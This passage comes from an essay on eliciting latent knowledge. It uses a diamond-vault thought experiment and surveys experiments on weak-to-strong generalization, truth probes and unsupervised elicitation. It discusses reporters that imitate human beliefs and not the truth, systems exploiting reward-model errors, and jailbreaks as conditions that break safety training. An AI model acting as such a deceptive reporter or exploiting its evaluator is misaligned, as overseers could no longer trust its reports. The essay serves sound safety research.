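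But a single misunderstanding can cause any number of coordinated errors. A system that takes "this reply is harmless" to mean "a human would judge this reply harmless" might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. R would then depend on how common this misunderstanding is among systems with a similar loss. Bengio and colleagues expect such a misunderstanding to fit the data badly, because the meaning of a statement must stay coherent across translations, measurements and conflicting claims. They treat this as a premise that experimenters should test, and they say their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem. Bengio also says he cannot completely rule out that the meaning of an unobserved variable will drift.

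The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data lead the posterior to underestimate a harm, a system that faithfully copies the posterior doesn't count as dangerous.

Critics of this programme doubt that a full posterior would be much better than an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that act as a sample from it. A defender replied that a posterior would cover the plausible accounts of harm more systematically and let users choose how much weight an account needs before they act on it. The difference matters most for improbable accounts. If one account has 10% of the posterior's weight, a random sample of four models will miss it about 66% of the time. A sample needs 299 models to have a 95% chance of including an account with a weight of 1%.

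However, a system that considers improbable hypotheses can become useless. One critic pointed out that the hypothesis "anything a human wouldn't understand is harmful" is unlikely to have a very low probability. Any system cautious enough to heed it would reject every plan that people don't already understand.

### When nobody can answer the question

The N−1 limit holds only if every question gets a correct answer, but the vault's owner most wants help with plans that people cannot judge correctly. Suppose only the direct translator and the human simulator remain, and a new plan leaves a perfect fake diamond on the pedestal. The two candidates disagree, so the reporter asks. The human sees what looks like a diamond in the footage and answers YES. The reporter eliminates the direct translator and never asks again, because only the human simulator is left. Asking has made the reporter less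 safe, since it would have rejected the plan if it had refused.

One reply is that people can spend more time on a question than they could on each training label. The owner might try the plan with a worthless stone, then open the vault and have a jeweller examine the contents. This would be too expensive for every plan, but she might manage it 34 times. Such a trial works for harms that show up during it, and less well for harms that appear years later or that no known test can detect. It also fails if the plan behaves differently when the stone is real.

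AI assistants could also help people answer harder questions. As with ARC's better-informed evaluators, this reduces the number of unanswerable questions without showing that none are left.

The owner can also decline to answer and reject the plan. This keeps the reporter conservative, but an unanswered question removes no candidates, so the number of refusals is no longer limited. Suppose nobody can judge plans in the grid whose first dial is above 6. The reporter can still learn that (2,0) is safe and (2,7) is not, and it can then approve 35 of the 56 safe plans, ten more than it could without asking. It will refuse the other 21 however often the search procedure proposes them. Every approval is correct if the true concept is on the list.

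For this to work, people must recognise which questions they cannot answer. But someone fooled by a fake diamond will usually feel sure of the answer. A cautious owner would therefore accept labels only for kinds of plans she has independent reason to think people can judge, much as she did when she chose the easy set.

Cohen and Hutter avoid part of this problem because their mentor doesn't judge plans made by others. He only chooses his own actions, and he can always choose ones he understands. They observe that a person might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as disastrous, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. But the agent learns to choose well among the sorts of things the mentor does, whereas its owner wanted an AI system partly to find plans that no human would think of.

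Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid that application. For the vault, that would mean not using some plans that might protect the diamond better than any plan people understand.

### Whether a learner can notice an unfamiliar case

A learner that asks for help must detect when it needs it. The vault's easy set is defined to be recognisable, so the reporter can always detect when a plan lies outside it. Most learners have only a sample of familiar cases and must infer which other cases are familiar.

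A learner cannot tell familiar plans from unfamiliar ones using the sample alone. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, and all the training plans come from a random half of them, which we call familiar. The learner has seen 50 different training plans. If it flags every plan it hasn't seen, it will flag 99% of the familiar ones. If it accepts some unseen plans, the sample doesn't help it choose the familiar ones, so on average it will accept unseen familiar plans at the same rate as unfamiliar ones. To do better, it needs an assumption about what familiar plans have in common, such as a measure of distance or a limited list of possible familiar sets.

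With enough data, the learner could see all 5,000 familiar plans and flag everything else. But even unlimited data would not help if familiar and unfamiliar sources could produce the same input. For example, a detector that receives only the forecast footage cannot distinguish a diamond from a fake if the footage is identical.

Correct examples may also not be enough to recognise false answers. Suppose an auditor must decide whether a reporter that answers YES to every plan is ever wrong. The plans are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and either all of them are safe or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The auditor sees an endless series of safe plans that eventually includes every safe plan. She may change her verdict as often as she likes, but she must eventually settle on the right one.

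No strategy can guarantee this. We can show her plans 1, 2, 3 and so on until she declares the reporter sound, which she must eventually do because all plans might be safe. We then repeat the plans she has already seen until she declares it unsound, which she must eventually do because those might be the only safe ones. We then show her new plans until she changes her mind again, and continue in the same way. She will eventually see every plan, so the reporter is sound, but she will never settle on that verdict.

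The task would be easy if the series also included labeled unsafe plans. The auditor could call the reporter sound until an unsafe plan appeared and unsound from then on. An owner who has records only of plans that went well therefore lacks important evidence, and she may be unable to get it for thefts that nobody noticed.

These arguments leave open how well detectors work when the cases do have something in common. The scores of Johnston and colleagues' detectors varied widely between subjects. A learner using one to decide when to ask would have asked at the right times on arithmetic but, with Llama, almost at random on city populations.

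## The view that ordinary generalisation is good enough, and the experiments that test it

The vault's owner would not need questions, refusals and detectors if ordinary training usually produced the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the developers have no reason to expect training to produce one equally capable system rather than another. Optimists think there are such reasons. Trained networks extrapolate in some ways much more often than in others, and their usual way may be close to what people intend.

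### Why training might favour the intended concept

If a reporter answers YES only where all consistent concepts agree, any one of those concepts can prevent a YES. In the grid of 100 plans, one odd concept, the diagonal part of the square, eliminated all 20 of the reporter's new YES answers, regardless of how implausible that concept was.

Suppose we instead assign the concepts different probabilities: 98% for the full square, 1% for its diagonal part, and 1% for the square without the plan (3,5). Then (3,5) has a 98% chance of being safe, and each of the other 19 plans has a 99% chance. A reporter that answers YES to all 20 has a 2% chance of being wrong about at least one of them. This falls short of the safety guarantee, but it is far more useful to the owner than 20 refusals. The figures are invented, so the optimistic case depends on whether training favours the intended concept this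 strongly.

People seem to have strong preferences of this kind. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, note that children hear very different samples of their language but arrive at similar rules for it. Such preferences let a learner generalise from few examples. For instance, a learner that considers only 1,000 concepts can find the right one with ten labels if each label rules out at least half of the remaining concepts.

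*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that large pretrained models should already represent the tasks that matter for safety. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts we are asking about. Burns and colleagues also mention Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to draw out.

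There is some evidence for this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which language models represented truth internally even when their outputs were unreliable. The representation was often linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the model's activations separated true statements from false ones. Somerstep, Polo and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model's feedback can improve a stronger one by drawing out a concept the stronger one already has. They also prove that simply fine-tuning the stronger model on the weak model's labels has fundamental limits, which a method based on refinement overcomes.

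However, a model that has learned human concepts from human writing has also learned to predict what people believe. Training may then find the human simulator as easily as the direct translator, and easy cases can't rule out the simulator because it answers them correctly.

### Whether training settles on one concept

If training strongly favours one concept, a network should extrapolate in much the same way each time we train it on the same labels. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

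On new sentence pairs from the same source, the copies performed almost identically, with accuracy ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering YES whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The right answer to every pair below is NO, and the table shows how often the best, average and worst copies wrongly answered YES.

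| First sentence | Second sentence | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 34% | 81% | 100% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 24% | 59% | 96% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The first two rows count against the idea that training settles on one concept, since chance differences between runs greatly affected how the copies extrapolated. The third row is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Every copy extrapolated in nearly the same way on those sentences, so training did consistently lead to one concept, but it was the wrong one. The ordinary test scores didn't show either problem.

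McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so which one training reaches is almost arbitrary. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 copies, those that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar lay in separate "basins", regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This suggests that more training of the same kind would not have moved a copy from the shortcut to the grammatical rule.

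BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may handle all these sentences correctly. McCoy and colleagues recommend either models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. The vault's owner can't extend the training data to cover plans that nobody can label.

### Whether the favoured concept is the intended one

Larger models extrapolate more predictably, at least from one size to another. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. They trained the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, repeating this for 69 such changes, or distribution shifts. Models with 13 billion and 30 billion parameters tended to succeed and fail on the same shifts, with a correlation of 0.95.

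The models sometimes generalised surprisingly well. After training on Python programming, the larger model, LLaMA-30B, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. These results alone would suggest that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

Other tests of that conclusion used shifts in which concepts that had agreed in training came into conflict. In one, the instruction asked for something simple and mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also favoured common human misconceptions, and preferred accurate answers even when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

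Clymer and colleagues measured a model's accuracy as a share of what it could achieve if it were trained on the new kind of example. LLaMA-30B averaged 85% on the shifts that changed only features such as subject or difficulty. It averaged 53%, close to guessing, on the shifts designed to separate concepts. Larger models did better on the first kind of shift but not on the second.

LLaMA-30B's choices matched the rule "prefer the response that is more likely as text" on 70% of the test examples and matched the correct answer on 66%. Clymer and colleagues don't think the model was simply applying the rule. They suggest that training may favour features that were common in the text the model first learned from, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak.

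Clymer and colleagues also tried seven techniques on the 15 most challenging shifts, including several that read the model's internal activations. The best technique performed close to guessing, or worse, on six of them. All these results measure average accuracy. The model only had to choose between two responses, so the tests don't measure the rate of false YES answers. They add that a reward model used to train another system must do well in the worst case, because that system may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

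Burns and colleagues ran a test closer to the vault, because all the training labels were correct and came from easy cases. They trained models to find the best first move in chess puzzles. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, a measure of how hard people find it. The easiest training set contained only puzzles rated 800 or below, and the hard test puzzles had ratings of at least 2,000. Training on easy puzzles improved the models on puzzles rated well above the training range, often up to 1,500 or more. On the hard puzzles, the trained models did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

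On language tasks, large models that learned only from easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally raised accuracy. These results are also averages, and they vary with the subject and with how much the hard cases differ from the easy ones.

### Strong models with weak teachers

In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, a small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, getting some wrong. A much stronger model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the stronger model for a future system that surpasses people.

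Burns and colleagues measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. A strong model that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

In tests on 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10%. In chess, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers.

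Adding a training term that reinforces the strong model's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, raised recovery on the language tasks. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is probably the most encouraging single result for the optimist. It fits the idea that the model already represents the right answers and training only has to elicit them.

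It does not measure how many of the remaining errors are false YES answers. In the example above, recovering 80% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 84%. The other 16% could all be false NO answers, which the vault's owner would tolerate, or all false YES answers, any of which could lose her the diamond. The additional term also strengthens confident predictions whether or not they are right.

The strong models copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell as training continued. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should make the strong model imitate the teacher perfectly, which agrees with Friedl and colleagues' first theorem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by bounding the strong model's error.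 It recommends using an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and limiting how long the strong model trains.

Yet larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. An optimist could take this as evidence that the human simulator is less of a threat than ARC feared. Burns and colleagues are more cautious, because pretraining had not explicitly taught their strong models to imitate weaker ones, so the teachers' mistakes may have been hard to copy. Future systems will have learned a great deal about how people think, so human mistakes may be easy for them to copy.

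They also tried a version of the iteration described earlier. In chess, the smallest model taught the largest through two models of intermediate size, each learning from the one before and teaching the next. This recovered more of the gap than direct teaching did, especially for the largest models. The gain was small on language tasks, and there was none on chatbot preferences. This process passed on labels that contained errors, unlike the iteration in the impossibility argument, so its success in chess is little evidence about whether a chain of perfectly reliable reporters is possible.

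### Whether truth is easy to find inside a model

A reporter can also read the model's activations instead of its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) devised the models that Johnston and colleagues later used to test anomaly detectors. Mallen's team trained 96 of these models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob.

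They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the model. In the most demanding test, a probe trained only on Alice's easiest questions had to give the correct answers to Bob's hardest ones, where the model's own output was unreliable. In the training data, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so the probe could learn to track either one.

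Probes on the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Averaged over models and questions, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that it scored a true statement above a false one in 79% of comparisons. A probe trained to match Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between these two scores, using only labels from easy questions.

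This supports the view that truth can be easy to find, but the results were uneven. The same method recovered 92% of the difference on questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and 40% on science questions. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by a rule that doesn't require hard questions, but they proposed the rule partly because they had seen how the probes extrapolated. The vault's owner would have to trust that a similar rule works for her predictor.

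AUROC also doesn't show where in the ranking a probe's errors fall, which is what she most needs to know. For example, two probes that each score 100 true and 100 false statements can both have an AUROC of 0.79 with very different rankings. The first ranks 21 false statements highest, then all the true ones, then the other 79 false ones. The second ranks 79 true statements highest, then all the false ones, then the other 21 true ones.

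With the second probe, the owner can set a cut-off that gives 79 correct YES answers and no false ones. With the first, any cut-off low enough to allow a single YES produces a false one. Mallen and colleagues report AUROC and not the rate of false YES answers at a chosen cut-off, so their result is compatible with either case. With either probe, the owner would need to know how it scores false statements of the hard kind to choose a cut-off for hard questions.

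Burns and colleagues found limits to how simply their models represented the right answers. On several language tasks, probes trained on the final layer with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model with the same labels reached 82%. *MechELK* (2026) combines several methods of locating, checking and drawing out knowledge inside a model. It identified such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. That is a success rate, and a conservative reporter also needs a limit on how often a method "finds" knowledge that is false.

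### Tests where something else is easier to find than truth

Experiments in 2025 produced more good results. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports Bao and colleagues' finding that probes trained on simple statements generalised to harder multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues had a model generate its own labels by searching for a set that was logically consistent and in which each label helped predict the others. On small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones.

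Canavan and colleagues suspected that the usual test sets made such methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth was the most salient feature, meaning the one a method finds most readily in the model. The sets also contained similar numbers of true and false statements, and every question had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods on the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model.

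Some of the methods used labels only from an easy task, judging statements about which of two things is larger. Others, called unsupervised elicitation methods, used no correct labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Features other than truth also have this property.

The first challenge was to find the truth when another feature was more salient. Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a professor believed one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. The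 professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most, which should worry the vault's owner because the human simulator also reports what somebody believes.

In another dataset, each political statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When prompted for political leaning, every method gave answers that matched it. When prompted for factual accuracy, nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning more closely. In a third dataset, of comments from news sites, the methods were prompted for whether a comment was sexually explicit. All but one gave answers that matched whether the comment was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better.

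The second challenge was training data with few or no examples of one kind. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75 at telling safe from malicious sequences. That method, the probe trained on the easy comparisons, reached 0.87 on the larger model because it never used the unbalanced data. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67.

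Imbalanced training data did not always hurt. On the mathematics problems, two of the unsupervised probes did as well or better when all the solutions in the training set were wrong, which surprised the researchers. They did significantly worse when all the solutions were right, which is the situation an owner would be in if their records contained only plans that went well.

The third challenge mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. Ideally this share is close to 100%, and it is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike. It was below 60% for every method, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. *3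 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their shorter account of the work, also reports that one method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

They tried two remedies. First, they combined the two kinds of training, hoping that unlabelled hard examples would reveal the salient features and labelled easy examples would exclude the wrong ones. Second, they built an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some of them tracked truth. They summed the probes' scores, weighting each probe either by how well it did on the easy task, which also brought in the first remedy, or by whether it agreed with the rest of the ensemble.

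Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods that followed factual accuracy rather than political leaning, but they did not succeed on the news comments. A single probe trained on both kinds of data failed on both datasets. Neither remedy solved the problem of mostly safe commands or the overconfidence about opinions. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the remedies sometimes help but are not reliable.

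A more conservative design would answer YES only when every probe in the ensemble did, instead of adding up their scores. Any one probe could then prevent a false YES, whereas with added scores a confident majority can outweigh a probe that tracks truth. The stricter rule might produce a YES very rarely, and it would still be wrong wherever all the probes made the same mistake. Canavan and colleagues did not test this rule, and they report accuracy, AUROC and relative confidence, not rates of false YES answers.

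Their tests have other limits. They did not fine-tune any models or use the methods of Burns and colleagues, and they required immediate answers without step-by-step reasoning. They also consider some of the datasets unrealistic, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics. Someone may still find a method that handles all three challenges, but for now the results show that good scores on standard questions depended partly on how the researchers chose them.

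### Cases that nobody can check

Researchers need the right answers to score a reporter, so Mallen and colleagues used questions whose answers they knew and withheld the labels of the hard ones during training. This is a sensible way to imitate the owner's problem, but every test question was one that somebody could answer.

Suppose the owner tests a reporter on 1,000 complicated plans that a team of experts spent months labelling correctly. A reporter that imitates the experts gets all 1,000 right, just as the direct translator does, so ARC's objection to collecting harder training labels applies to this test too.

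The test is still worth running because it would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer or relies on a shortcut like BERT's. Failure on these plans is good evidence that the reporter is unsafe, but success rules out only wrong reporters whose mistakes the experts can recognise.

Clymer and colleagues compare their benchmark to a wind tunnel, where engineers test parts before anyone flies with them. If a method succeeds across many large and varied changes, it is more likely to succeed on the next one. The comparison holds only to the extent that the changes researchers can test resemble the change to cases people cannot judge. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgments. They suggest testing on tasks where models already outperform people but the right answer is still available, such as predicting the next word of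 a text.

Another difference Burns and colleagues identify is that their models' pretraining data probably included many of the test tasks in some form, since people discuss such questions online. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. They began to study this problem with an image model pretrained without classification labels. When they trained it on a weaker model's labels, it classified pictures considerably better than the weaker model did. But people can classify those pictures too, and the researchers used correct labels to measure the improvement.

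Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate unsupervised method could go undetected until it failed catastrophically. If someone used an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, there would be no correct labels to score it against. In the vault, the camera would show a diamond on the pedestal whether the reporter's YES was right or wrong.

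## Whether unfamiliar cases have right answers, and whether finding them takes human values

So far we have assumed that every case has a right answer, even if nobody can find it. The safety guarantee depends on this, because a YES is false only if the true answer is NO. But a plan might leave the vault in a state so strange that people have no agreed way to apply the word "diamond" to it. A YES would then be neither right nor wrong.

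Proponents of the impossibility argument think people extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations according to what they want. A learner that extends those concepts correctly would therefore have to know something about human values, and the labels from the easy set don't contain that knowledge.

### The foreign pilot

One of the proponents describes a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Whether a pilot had a licence was a plain fact that didn't depend on those reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence, and the organisers had to decide how to classify the newcomer.

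They could have applied the rule literally, for example, or counted long experience abroad as equivalent to a licence. An organiser worried about the law would prefer the first, and one worried only about accidents might prefer the second, even if both agreed on every fact about the pilot.

The proponents see concepts as how finite minds summarise the world. Good concepts follow real divisions in nature, but there are too many of these to keep track of, so people choose among them according to their goals. People adjusted the boundaries between species in much the same way once they understood genetics and natural selection.

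We can often avoid the choice by using more basic terms. We can list the newcomer's flights and the missing document instead of asking whether the newcomer is "really" a qualified pilot. The proponents accept this, but point out that nobody knows how to break every concept down into perfectly precise parts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to do this for all of science, starting from sensory experience, in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), but failed.

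### Where the information about values could come from

ELK was supposed to avoid having to teach human values to a machine. The reporter answers factual questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and people then use their own values to decide whether to carry out the plan. The training data therefore leave out questions like "Should we go ahead?"

The proponents say this division of labour fails when a plan leads to a strange enough situation. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" then becomes "Would this still count as a diamond for our purposes?" A system could learn everyone's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict how people would revise them.

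This makes it puzzling how any identifier could extend the concept all the way, as repeated use of one seemed to allow, because it would have to learn what we want from labels that don't refer to what anyone wants. The proponents think an identifier that stops in time is just as puzzling, because people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, and the identifier needs information about those goals to recognise that point.

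One critic replied that the information comes from the proponents' assumptions that a true boundary exists and that the identifier can keep extending its answers without error. The critic is right, but the puzzle remains because the proponents doubt that any real method could satisfy those assumptions.

A better reply is that the identifier has other inputs besides the labels. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove that a short program can't be expected to create much new information about the data it has to predict, even if it makes random choices. Useful information must already be available from what they call the learner's information vantage point, which includes everything the learner can look up. For an identifier, this includes the predictor's trace. A predictor trained on human writing has probably learned a great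 deal about what people want, while one trained only on footage of a vault may have learned almost nothing about that.

So the system as a whole may contain information about values even though the labels do not. But the identifier would have to use that information when it extends the concept to unfamiliar cases. The owner's purposes never changed the label of an easy case, so training on those labels does not teach the identifier to take those purposes into account.

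### A mirrored diamond and a mirrored dog

The proponents' main example is a plan for robotic surgery that would turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image, atom by atom. Its organs would all be in perfect condition, but it would starve. Many molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and the dog's digestion would no longer fit the forms found in food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this would learn nothing from an autopsy, because every organ would look normal.

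If a plan left a mirror-image diamond in the vault, we would say that the diamond was still there. The proponents conclude that a reporter must treat reflection as harmless for diamonds but dangerous for dogs, although it may treat moving and turning as harmless for both. They think this is because of what we value about each. A designer could forbid reflections, but other changes would raise the same problem.

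Physics explains part of the difference. A perfect diamond crystal has the same structure as its mirror image, so reflecting a diamond changes only details such as its outline and the position of its flaws. A dog's proteins differ from their mirror images, and a predictor that modelled the chemistry could forecast, without any knowledge of values, that a mirrored dog would lose weight and die. Moving a dog can also harm it, since the plan might move it to the bottom of a lake. The consequences of each change are matters of fact, and values determine which of them we care about. For example, the mirrored dog would also have its markings on the other side, but its owner probably wouldn't mind.

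It isn't obvious whether "Is the dog healthy?" was the wrong question or whether the concept of health no longer applied. A dog locked in an empty room is healthy today but will starve, so a true YES never guaranteed that the dog would live. The proponents themselves say that "Will the dog be able to eat food from planet Earth?" would reveal the problem. That question has a clear answer, which suggests that the owner asked about the wrong thing.

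On the other hand, "healthy" could mean that the dog's organs are in good condition or that its body can live on ordinary food. In ordinary dogs these go together so closely that the owner may never have chosen between them. If she had no view about which she meant, there may be no fact about whether the mirrored dog is healthy.

Even so, the example doesn't show that the right question has no answer. Everyone can agree on what will happen to the dog and that the owner would hate it. Her difficulty is that she doesn't know which question to ask. This is a serious problem for a scheme that leaves the final decision to people, because they can judge a plan only by the answers to questions they have thought of.

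### Grue

Philosophers have studied the underlying difficulty since long before ELK. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past observations don't determine which prediction we should make. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives a version of his definition in which an object is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then.

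Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first observed after 2050. Everybody predicts that those will be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that prediction.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose we also define "bleen" as blue if observed before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem the more complicated word to them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adds that many ordinary words might need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental to reality. If a predictor used such fundamental terms, a preference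 for simple reporters could work against "diamond".

Goodman answered that we trust "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many past predictions. In the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued instead that green things belong together in a way that grue things do not. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection favoured those whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. Science later improves on this inborn sense. For example, biologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, although it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

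Both answers help explain why two people who share a language and an evolutionary history can learn each other's concepts from a few examples, but neither guarantees that a predictor trained on footage will group things as we do. A language model inherits many entrenched words, but it also learns what people tend to believe.

Ebtekar and colleagues explain why past success can't justify such preferences on its own. They ask us to guess a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, given that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But in arithmetic modulo 19, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19, the function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits, and it maps 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

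They then imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one of these functions. Each day, only the creatures that give the right answer survive. After three days, the survivors all give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common in the original population, the survivors do no better than chance with a new number on the fourth day. They do better only if the original population favoured functions like the right one. Selection can therefore strengthen a useful preference but can't create one in a population that has no preferences.

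*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats the oddly defined word "grue" as one instance of a general problem in science, that of explaining why scientists take some models seriously and ignore others that fit the data just as well. It argues that a solution for grue alone would not be enough.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann described a different difficulty in "Verifiability" (1945). He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He also imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. The existing rules for using "cat" and "gold" don't cover these cases, because nobody who used the words had thought about such a case.

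Waismann called this possibility "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. A stricter definition can make a vague word such as "heap" more precise. People can also define "gold" more strictly, but they can't anticipate everything that might happen, so any definition will leave some possible cases undecided.

With grue, the speaker means something definite and the learner has to find out what. If we meant "green", a blue emerald first observed in 2051 is not green, even if a learner that chose "grue" expected it to be blue. In Waismann's cases, the speaker hasn't yet settled on a meaning that covers the new situation, so even a perfect record of everything she had ever said or thought about gold might not determine whether "gold" applies.

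Goodman's problem mainly threatens the generalisation guarantee. A learner that answers NO wherever the possible meanings give different answers remains conservative, but it may never answer YES outside the easy set, as in the grid of 100 plans.

Waismann's problem threatens the safety guarantee, because the guarantee's definition doesn't cover cases that have no true answer yet. Suppose a plan turns the diamond into a substance that passes every jeweller's test but gives off an unknown radiation. If there is no true answer yet to whether it is still a diamond, a YES isn't false. Taken literally, the definitions would then let a reporter count as both conservative and helpful by answering YES only to easy cases and to unsettled ones like this. To prevent that, we would have to require that YES be the settled answer, and the reporter would have to recognise which answers people have settled.

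### Grue in safety training

Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's problem to AI systems trained to give safe answers. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the system. They define "saferous" to mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe training answer is also saferous, so it is just as accurate to say that the developers trained the system to be saferous. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

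In the vault example, E might be "the plan operates only one actuator". A saferous reporter would be right about every single-actuator plan, but would start approving thefts among plans that operate more than one. The restricted version of the true concept would only make the owner miss useful plans.

This is Goodman's problem, because the developers know that they mean "safe". They can test whether some conditions matter by changing them. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) recommends evaluating safety training by how well it carries over to questions increasingly far from the training examples. Its experiments train models on 500 examples of helpfulness and 500 of safety. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples come from one category, so the experiments can test whether what a model learns from one kind of danger extends to others. Such tests can't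 cover conditions that nobody has thought to change.

Ebtekar and colleagues also suggest judging whether an error comes from the algorithm by asking whether an ideal learner with the same data and background information would make it too. Their ideal learner, a form of Solomonoff induction, considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Image classifiers, for example, sometimes recognise water birds by the water behind them. If the ideal learner would do the same, a better algorithm won't help, and the developers must work out what information about birds they have that the learner lacks. Nobody can compute what the ideal learner would do, so the comparison is more a way of thinking about errors than a practical test. It suits the dog example well, because an owner who has never heard of left-handed molecules can't supply the missing information.

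### Leaving out the ambiguous cases

One critic of the impossibility argument pointed out that C should contain only cases where the question has a clear answer. The argument's proponents therefore can't use cases of open texture to show that an identifier gives wrong answers.

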